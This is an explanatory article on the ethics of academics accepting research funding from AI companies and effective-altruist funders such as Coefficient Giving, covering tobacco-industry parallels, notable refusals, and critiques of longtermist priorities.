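# Academics' ethical reservations about funding from AI companies and effective-altruist philanthropy

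## Who pays for academic research on AI safety, and on what terms

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In the technical part, computer scientists test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, or look for training methods that make a model follow its instructions reliably. Other parts need expertise from outside computer science. A company that writes rules for a chatbot has to choose between strict prohibitions, such as never lying or coercing, and weighing harms against benefits, a choice moral philosophers have argued about for centuries. Legal scholars study who should pay when an AI system does damage, economists study how competition affects companies' caution, and psychologists study how people come to trust a machine.

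Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now offer academics in these fields money for such work, as do governments and philanthropies linked to the effective altruism movement. Some academics refuse money from the companies or the philanthropies, some accept it on conditions, and some see nothing wrong with it. The strength of each position depends partly on how much money is available and what the funder can ask for in return.

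### Companies, philanthropies and governments

Individual gifts from companies are easy to find, but their total is hard to work out. Google gave $10 million (probably Canadian dollars) for a chair honouring Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who worked at both Google and the University of Toronto, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. The chair is for an expert in AI, who need not work on safety. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a $15 million programme to help mathematicians cope with AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Only some of that work, such as checking results produced by AI systems, is close to AI safety research. Anthropic's share also includes computing and access to its Claude models, so the cash committed is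 less than the announced figure.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, told Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that it typically asks which charities and which careers would benefit others the most. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the idea to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life, and lists three main causes today: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risk from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy developed alongside it to investigate and recommend grants, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures as it took on other donors. This history of the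 two organizations comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

Transformer's comparison of Coefficient's lifetime giving with the pledges of Anthropic's founders implies that Coefficient has given roughly $4 billion to all causes, including malaria nets. In October 2025, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Some of its money goes to organisations outside universities, such as the non-profit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Universities also receive grants. Good Ventures gave US$700,000 towards Hinton's safety work, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026).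 Google gave many times that amount for the chair in his name.

Public money also reaches the social sciences and law. The US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology put $20 million into TRAILS, a consortium of four universities (Ventsias 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). Its latest round gave five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each. One team, a systems engineer and a psychologist, will study why people react differently to the same AI failure. These are small sums for a research team, and American agencies face cuts. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* found almost no money for independent safety work in China, because Chinese charity law steers private giving towards causes the state approves. The dispute over accepting private money is therefore, for now, mostly among academics in North America and Britain.

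Much larger sums may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that this figure comes from a model she could not verify, and that it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since listed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Transformer had valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, so the estimate tripled within the year, and it could fall just as quickly. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin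 Chen (2026), a grant-maker in the field, reports asking colleagues how likely the leading companies were to lose some 80% of their value within two years. One colleague had got an answer of 10% from Claude and thought the real figure was, if anything, higher. Nobody knows how much of the money would go to universities, or to AI safety at all.

### What the payer can ask for

The form of support matters as much as the amount. Contracts vary and many are private, so the table shows only common practice.

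| Form of support | Say over topic | Say over data | Say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Donor picks the recipient and perhaps a broad purpose | None | None |
| Sponsored research agreement | Both sides agree a plan of work in advance | Contract settles ownership; the company may supply confidential data | Sponsor can often read drafts first and ask for a delay |
| Fellowship | Funder or host names a theme and picks people | Usually none | Usually none |
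| Consultancy | Client sets the task | Client usually owns the output | Client's consent usually necessary |
| Computing credits | No formal say | Work runs on the provider's machines | Rarely any |
| Model access | Provider decides which models and settings to open | Provider may keep records of the queries | None for public models; early access can bring confidentiality terms |
| Part-time employment | Employer directs the paid hours | Employer owns the work | Employer's approval usually necessary |

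Sponsored research agreements set out the sponsor's rights more explicitly than other forms of funding. The company and the university agree in writing on what the researchers will do, by when, and who owns the results. The sponsor normally has the right to see drafts so that it can remove trade secrets or file a patent, and universities usually insist on a time limit for this review, often a month or two. The limit prevents the sponsor from vetoing publication, but a researcher may still soften a paragraph because the sponsor will read it.

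A donor who makes a gift exercises nearly all of their control by choosing the recipient. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.1 million over five years in general support for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* records another $3.08 million for operating costs. Support of this kind lets the recipient choose its projects. But the institute already gave priority to questions that a person trying to do the most good would face and that ordinary academic research would probably miss, so its funder had little reason to specify projects.

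Fellowships let a funder specify the subject of research more precisely. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered one to two years' salary, plus research and travel costs, for work on whether AI systems might be conscious or have moral status. Longview, which advises wealthy donors and organises grants for them, ran the call with two other funders. Applicants could reach any conclusion, but only on that subject. Universities can also run fellowships that carry a company's name. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy offers a Microsoft Visiting Research Scholar post, but this has not stopped it from inviting postdoctoral applicants, in the same advertisement, *2027-28 Fellows Applications are Now Open!* (2026), to work on "decentralizing power away from big AI labs".

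Some companies fund researchers through an intermediary. In the mathematics programme, the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, manages the money and chooses the recipients, partly through an open call. Its president, David Spergel, said that the community should lead the discussion of these tools, "not any single company or institution". The companies still helped to shape the programme's purpose. NDTV reports that OpenAI said its $5 million would help mathematicians understand and build on results from AI, "including the results we recently published".

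Many academics depend on computing credits and model access, which come with few written demands. CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, a note from a University of California research institute on a Washington Post article, describes universities that cannot afford the computing power for industry-scale work and must often collaborate with companies to get it. In it, David Evan Harris of Berkeley points out that a company can influence which areas get attention without censoring anybody. Companies can also easily withdraw access to a model. When a company retires a model or closes a researcher's account, nobody outside can repeat experiments that relied on it.

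Consultancy and employment tie researchers most closely to whoever pays them. A consultant answers the client's question for a fee, and the client usually decides who sees the answer. Some researchers work part-time for a company, which directs some of their week, and keep their university title; others leave the university for good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He showed his essay about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, and added that he spoke only for himself. Professors do not normally show their essays to the university's press office before publication.

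### Two grants to philosophers

*New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg 2026) reports that Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics (LSE) $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. The group, led by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, will focus mainly on the largest challenges that could come from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of an industrial revolution. It will also study the theory of value and rational choice, and how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. Mogensen worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, so Good Ventures is again funding a line of research, and in part a researcher, that it supported before.

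The group's first job advertisement, LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, gives its staff a good deal of freedom. It offers two four-year posts. The holders must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set, and the ability to do research on transformative AI is "desirable but not essential". These terms are looser than the announcement would suggest. The limits come from the group's mission, which is to examine the priorities that follow from impartial concern for wellbeing. A philosopher who thinks that rights or democratic control matter more could argue for that view from inside the group, but would be disputing its starting assumption.

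The same LSE centre also hosted a project funded by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. LSE's *CPNSS Research Officers for the ‘Your Boss is a Machine’* advertised two posts on protecting workers' autonomy when software manages them. The pay scale is the same as in the other advertisement, but the posts last two years, half as long. A young philosopher comparing the two would notice the shorter term, though one pair of advertisements proves nothing about the field.

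In Toronto, Longview Philanthropy is funding an Artificial Consciousness Initiative led by the philosopher Andrew Lee. Weinberg calls the grant large but gives no amount. The University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative* page describes a three-year pilot that supports a postdoctoral fellow, workshops and partnerships with other institutes. The team will study how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, what its experiences would be like, what ethical status it would have, and what risks come with more capable AI. Lee says the project assumes only that these questions deserve to be taken seriously, not that any present or future system is conscious. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* gives much the same reason for funding this research. Most of the programme falls outside AI safety in the narrow sense of preventing harm by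 AI, since it also concerns harm to AI.

The two groups belong to a small circle of philosophers. Christian Tarsney, a core member of the Toronto group, will speak at the London group's first workshop in December 2026, according to PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Philosophers who work on the same subject tend to meet, but where a few related funders pay for much of that work, the people best able to judge a grant often hold one themselves.

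### Conflict of interest and three separate worries

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a researcher's money or ties could influence professional judgement, whether or not they do. A postdoc on the LSE grant who wrote a paper arguing that AI deserves more attention than malaria would have a conflict of interest even if she would have written the same paper on a public salary. Readers cannot tell whether the funding influenced her, so they have grounds to check her reasoning more carefully. The appearance of influence matters for the same reason. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies.

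Corporate capture occurs when a research field that is supposed to study or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. This can happen even if none of the field's results are false, because the people who would have asked awkward questions never get jobs. A field with many conflicts of interest can avoid capture if enough researchers with other funding check the work.

Critics of this funding often conflate three worries that need different evidence. One is that the money changes the findings researchers report. This worry is most direct for consultancy, employment and sponsored agreements, because the payer sees the work before the public does.

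Even if every paper is honest, a funder can change which questions a field studies by choosing whom and what to pay for. Gifts and fellowships can do this without restricting publication. In a comment on Weinberg's notice, a reader using the pseudonym "despondent" called the two initiatives excellent news, given how few jobs the profession advertises in the philosophy of AI. The commenter was almost certainly being ironic, and was objecting to what philosophers will work on rather than questioning their honesty.

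The last worry is that a company that employs or funds respected scholars may look more careful than it is, whatever the scholars find. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, a digest of press comment, reports the fear that hiring philosophers lets firms make a public show of commitment to safety. Philanthropies have no model to sell, but funding universities could make their view of which problems matter most seem more respectable. A guaranteed right to publish protects findings but does little to limit funders' influence over research questions or the reputation they gain. An open call under an outside foundation, as in the mathematics programme, gives researchers more say over the questions, but the announcement still names Anthropic and OpenAI.

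## The case for refusing money from AI companies

Some academics think that no contract or disclosure rule can deal with these worries, and that people who study AI's effects on society should not take the industry's money. Their main precedent is the tobacco industry, which funded a great deal of respectable university research in the second half of the twentieth century while defending a product that killed its customers. Some universities stopped taking tobacco money in the early 2000s. These academics believe that technology companies are repeating this history and that universities should act sooner this time.

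### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the most detailed comparison with the tobacco industry. One Abdalla was a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the other was at Harvard Medical School. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They use histories of the industry to identify four aims that tobacco companies pursued by funding academics, and look for a counterpart to each among 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

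In 1954, after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies tried to look socially responsible by printing a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council could claim over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and lawyers usually chose the projects. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Partnership on AI as a parallel in the technology industry. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded it in 2016, and charities and universities joined. The human rights organisation Access Now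 later resigned, having found no sign that the partnership changed how its member companies behaved.

Tobacco funding also bought influence over universities' events and decisions. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for an annual conference at Toronto's law faculty after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The parallel with technology companies is weaker here. At least two of the 14 companies sponsored NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, at the highest level every year from 2015, and nearly all its ethics workshops had an organiser with a current or recent company tie. This shows that the companies were present, but Abdalla and Abdalla give no example of a technology company punishing a university as Imperial did.

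The third aim was to steer individual scientists' questions. The council favoured research that blamed lung cancer on something other than tobacco, such as keeping pet birds, or that studied the biology of cancer without mentioning tobacco. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff on certain topics. This affects academics who write papers with Google's employees. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that grants to universities go through similar checks, but they have no evidence.

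Finally, the tobacco industry looked for friendly academics to put in front of legislators. Philip Morris sought European scientists with no previous tobacco ties to testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding. Vanian (2017), in *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers*, describes a law professor who asked Google for "$5,000, like last time" for his work on a conference and later said he should have disclosed the sponsorship. Google replied that it requires the academics it funds to disclose the money.

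Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can shift research without a plan, because people who need grants learn to write proposals that the funder will like. They note that Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a rival, supported the organisation that wrote it. They do not claim that technology companies intend to influence research in this way. The tobacco companies' motives came out only through years of litigation, and nobody has comparable documents for technology companies.

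### What the faculty count can show

Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to measure how common this funding was. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies, and marked anyone whose website gave too little information as unknown. The last column below is calculated from their counts. The lower figure assumes that none of the unknowns had received company money, and the higher figure assumes that all of them had.

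| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Abdalla and Abdalla treat the 58% funding rate among ethics authors as evidence that companies can influence what ethicists work on. But the rate is the same for everyone working on AI, so the companies do not seem to have favoured people who write about ethics. Companies' general interest in AI probably explains the result, a possibility that Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider AI group to check.

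When they added graduate funding, internships and jobs, the share with some tie rose to 84% of all faculty with a known record (125 of 148), and to 32 of the 33 ethics authors. The method inflates these figures because one internship was enough to count as a tie, but ruling out every tie took a full record of someone's career. People without ties were therefore more likely to be classed as unknown.

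The count leaves out the size of the awards and whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from the others. A professor who won a small prize fifteen years earlier counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's money. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite departments cannot represent academia in general, and they did not survey philosophy, law or economics departments. The data also predate Anthropic and ChatGPT. Craig Callender, a philosopher who shares their concern, called the paper "already dated" and its dataset "super small" in a comment on O'Connor and Callender (2026), *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. The count does show that company money was common in these departments by 2020, so a strict rule against it would have affected a large part of their staff.

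### Dependence on company computing

A researcher who turns down every grant may still need a company's computers. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021), a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the previous decade's progress came mainly from more data and computing power and owed little to new science. Because a few companies control those resources, universities need their cooperation to work on current AI. That gives the companies a say in what academics study and in what the public learns about the companies. She compares this to the Cold War, when she says the American military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented.

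Whittaker's premise about new science is open to dispute, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new technique when researchers published it in 2017. But most of them worked at Google, so the example supports her conclusion about who controls the field.

Whittaker also describes how companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, circulated on a mailing list, she writes that companies fund and promote "their weakest critics". She means people who may sincerely see bias as a software fault that better engineering can repair, and who take the companies' size and the spread of AI for granted. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the ties she has in mind, such as company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and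 the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

In later posts on social media, Whittaker wrote that academics can either pay full price for computing, which none of them can afford at the scale of the largest models, or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company, for instance through a joint appointment. Whittaker also opposes the usual remedy, in which governments buy companies' computing for universities, because it would send public money to the same few firms and make their systems the normal way to do research. Universities have far less computing than AI companies do. The Wilson Center's *Research Universities Will Determine Who Wins the Tech Marathon* compares 300 advanced Nvidia chips at Princeton with 350,000 at Meta.

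This argument is strongest in computer science, where researchers would also lose the most by refusing. Philosophers and lawyers need hardly any computing, so they can decline a company's help and work much as before. They usually need a funder for their salaries.

### People who have refused

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, turned down Google's money for a paper arguing against antitrust regulation of search engines. Vanian reports that Crane granted the money was good but said it "does get in the way of objective academic research". The paper already favoured Google's position, so the money would have changed little in it but would have given readers a reason to distrust it.

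Luke Stark turned down money from Google because of how it had treated two of its own researchers. Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied in November 2020 for an award of up to $60,000 with no conditions attached. He applied because he thought Google was building a strong ethical AI team, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ. In December one of the team's two leaders, Timnit Gebru, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google then fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its code of conduct. When Google offered Stark the award in March 2021, he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". He added that he might work with Google again once its leaders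 had addressed the harm they had done.

Stark objected to Google's treatment of its researchers and gave no sign of thinking that the award would bias his own work. But according to Gebru, Google told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, so an outside academic might reasonably wonder how the company would respond to unwelcome findings it had paid for.

Other academics objected to the same events. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said that he could no longer accept money from a company that treated its employees this way. He works on storage systems, and nobody had accused Google of suppressing research in that field. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that Gebru helped to found, had halted Google's sponsorship in early March, before Stark declined his award. Google had sponsored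 it every year since 2018. A Google spokesperson said that Stark was the first person to turn down one of more than 6,500 grants over 15 years. That figure leaves out academics who never applied, but it suggests that open refusal was very rare.

The larger protests since then have been mostly about AI products. In June 2025, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, a letter by Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, asked Dutch universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it from student assignments and stop repeating the industry's claims for it. The letter has 2,078 signatures, some from people outside universities. The signatories also ask universities, in one sentence, to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies, and say in another that scholarly discussion must be free of conflicts of interest from industry funding. Those relationships could include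 software licences as well as grants, since the signatories also complain that universities misspend their funds on these companies. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University and one of the letter's organisers, addressed research money more directly in *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, saying that industry funding "creates the risk of distorting scientific knowledge", as it had in the past. A year after receiving the letter, Radboud's executive board had not replied.

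Edinburgh was paying OpenAI for a service, not taking its money, when more than 350 people signed a letter in March 2026 asking the university to let the contract lapse. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026) lists their grounds as lawsuits over harm and deaths, data breaches, the pay of content moderators, energy use, and OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The university promised to discuss the letter with its organisers, and OpenAI called the letter's claims misleading. Staff at Utrecht made a complaint closer to Whittaker's in their *Open letter to the Executive University Board*, about the university's reliance on Microsoft, Google and Amazon for email, documents and storage.

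An academic could sign the Edinburgh letter and accept a research grant from Google without contradiction, or refuse company grants and still use ChatGPT every day. The number of signatures on these letters is therefore a poor measure of how many academics oppose company funding of research.

### From a company's interest to a reason to refuse

Academics who refuse company money rely on two arguments, which lead to different rules. The argument from independence applies to any company, however well it behaves, because every company has a stake in what researchers find out about its products, but it covers only research on those products. Abdalla and Abdalla would allow company money for technical problems but would require financial independence of anyone who claims to study the technology's effects on society. AI safety research does not fit neatly into either category. Testing whether a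 model will help someone build a weapon is a technical problem, but it also shows whether the company's product is dangerous, so on their reasoning the tester should probably not take the company's money.

The argument from complicity, which motivated Stark and Chidambaram, depends on what a particular company has done. It applies to research on any subject, including storage systems, but stops applying if the company reforms. Guaranteeing researchers full freedom to publish would not answer it.

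A risk of bias is not enough to justify refusing money on grounds of independence. Governments and charities have interests too, and nobody concludes that academics should refuse all funding. Those who argue for refusal must also show that weaker protections, such as disclosure, fail. Abdalla and Abdalla approvingly quote the view that disclosure only signals a problem and that it is better to end or severely restrict the relationship. But O'Connor and Callender, who study the same tobacco history, are asking philosophy journals for disclosure, not refusal. Callender thinks cutting ties is right in special cases, such as tobacco money in public health. In a discussion, the philosopher Victor Kumar asked him whether AI companies were less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why academics should not cut ties with them too, but Callender did not answer there.

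Kumar's question shows how much the tobacco comparison depends on a judgement about harm. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the damage is harder to prove than a smoker's death. They also say they chose the comparison partly because it provokes disgust, since academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. Provoking disgust is a fair way to get readers' attention, but it is not evidence about AI companies.

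Another difference is that anyone can buy a cigarette and test it, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical work on these companies' systems is nearly impossible unless the companies open them to researchers. They want laws that would force companies to do so. Until such laws exist, a researcher who refuses all dealings with a company may lose the chance to study its systems properly, and one who refuses only its money still needs its permission to do so.

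Individual refusals may also make a field worse by the refusers' own standard. *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients* (Saei, 2021) reports 77 awards in the first year of the programme Stark applied to, and a company can usually find another good applicant. If the academics who worry most about influence withdraw, the funded group will consist of those who worry least. Refusers can reply that a respected name is worth more to a company than an obscure one. Callender points out that in the disputes over tobacco and climate change a small minority of industry-funded work had an outsized effect on legislators and the press, so a few withdrawals by the right people could matter. Collective refusals avoid the problem of replacement better, since Google could not sponsor FAccT through somebody else after the conference ended its agreement.

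Refusing a company's money only for sensitive topics protects those topics from its influence, but if the company is a large donor, it also leaves them with less money than the recipient's other research. This seemingly reasonable compromise follows Abdalla and Abdalla's line between technical and social questions. A Stanford research centre tried something similar when it promised not to spend Google's money on privacy research. ProPublica's *Stanford Promises Not to Use Google Money for Privacy Research* reports that a researcher there had earlier helped to expose violations for which Google paid a $22.5 million fine. Stanford and Google both said the change had nothing to do with that work, but the law professor James Grimmelmann found the condition "glaring".

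Refusing money is much harder for some academics than for others. Stark said that his department had enough funding and that the award would have been extra, and he acknowledged that many people could not afford to do the same. A postdoc whose contract is about to end, or a computer scientist whose experiments need thousands of hours on expensive chips, might have to give up the research. After leaving Google, Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute to work without the industry's money, starting with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations and two other funders. Biometric Update reports that she planned to turn to other philanthropies if her research upset one of these funders. An academic who wants to study catastrophic risks from AI has fewer alternatives, because so much of the philanthropic money for that work comes from Coefficient Giving.

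## The objections to effective-altruist philanthropy

Some academics distrust money from Coefficient Giving and its donors, even though these funders, unlike Google, do not sell AI models. They raise four independent objections: the donors worry too much about human extinction and too little about the harm AI does now, researchers are afraid to criticise donors when there are so few of them, the donors have close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a philanthropist's fortune can turn out to be stolen.

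### Extinction and present harms

Critics think that effective-altruist donors helped to tilt AI safety research towards the risk of human extinction. On the simplest definition, AI safety research covers any harm by AI, whether a future system escapes human control and kills everybody or an employer's software turns down good applicants because of their race. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call that definition appealing but find it in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk.

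Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how people come to share this priority. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's web forums. They examine these forums along with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and their account doesn't involve anyone suppressing results. In 2022, grants from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, strengthened and enlarged the community.

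Much of this is true of any discipline. Economists also recruit students through reading groups and judge one another's work by shared standards. But one rich donor could enlarge this community unusually quickly, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring groups in depth, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on present harms, so they cannot say whether one group grew at the other's expense. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more sympathetic account, in which researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

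Timnit Gebru, the researcher who left Google in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future should be a leading moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the eugenics movement because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism. They argue that billionaires who hold these views, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and that this money drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost anything. They say nobody can test such a system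 properly because nobody has specified what it should and should not do. *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

Ozy Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative and, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs. That looseness is a problem for an academic deciding about a grant. Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires also includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, whereas Coefficient Giving pays people to look for its dangers. The history of an idea also cannot settle whether a particular model would help someone make a pathogen. But Gebru and Torres's argument about testing does not depend on that history, and a funder who supports safety research on general-purpose systems ought to have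 an answer to it.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the most wellbeing in total, whoever enjoys it) and a strong form of longtermism. They show how this approach shapes the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential risk, as well as extinction. By this definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would be a catastrophe in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

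Cremer and Kemp also explain why present people can count for so little in this approach. Expected value multiplies how good an outcome is by how likely it is. One of the lower estimates they cite, by Jason Matheny, is that 10¹⁶ people could come to exist if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷), more than almost any charity could save today. Cremer and Kemp object that few people believe in this approach and that relying on it alone is risky when moral philosophers disagree, though they do not say it is wrong. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

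There is less evidence that donors caused the approach to dominate. Cremer and Kemp say only that it "appears to resonate with key funders", and cite essays by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. They also counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI up to December 2021, and noted that not all of it went to existential risk. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, link a large growth of interest and support in the field to the rise of effective altruism after 2009. This is the same Torres cited above, so the paper is not a fully independent source.

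Funders can reply that donors may set priorities, just as a cancer charity does not wrong heart patients by focusing on cancer. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. A RAND spokesman said that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought it unrealistic to expect this of Congress, which in his view attends to a technology issue once and then moves on.

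His point is weaker for universities, which can study several things at once, although they too have a limited number of posts. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian also called the extinction scenario "speculative science fiction", but the companies themselves now talk about it differently. In June 2026 Anthropic said that companies should agree on a way to pause if people risked losing control of self-improving AI (Gamboa 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). Gebru and Torres would probably answer that the company is again describing itself as a guardian while it builds the product.

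### Fear of offending a few donors

*Democratising Risk* became better known for its reception than for its argument. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. In it, both criticised a worldview they associated with their own institutes' backers.

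When Cremer and Kemp published the paper in December 2021, Cremer described its review and reception in a post on an effective-altruist forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer 2021). The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. The pair had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Cremer wrote that some reviewers tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars privately told the pair that criticising central figures in effective altruism could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them but said they would not have dared to write it. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

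This is one side's account of private conversations, and it gives no names. But her complaint is mainly about fear, which can stop people from writing even when the donor would never have punished them.

Several grant-makers replied under the post. One wrote that such criticism would not count as a "black mark" in his decisions. Another said that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The manager of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said it wanted to fund critiques of popular ideas in the movement, and MacAskill offered money or other help to people doing such work. All the direct testimony about how funders would behave is reassuring, but it is hard to check. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that they turn down the great majority of proposals and that outsiders usually guess the reasons wrongly. That is very likely true, so a critic whose application fails cannot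 find out whether the criticism played a part.

Some criticism was still published. The paper reappeared in 2024 as a chapter in an academic anthology, where Cremer and Kemp say that the dominant approach suits elites who are themselves adding to existential risk. In the Vox essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) described existential-risk research as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". These publications don't show how many papers people decided not to write.

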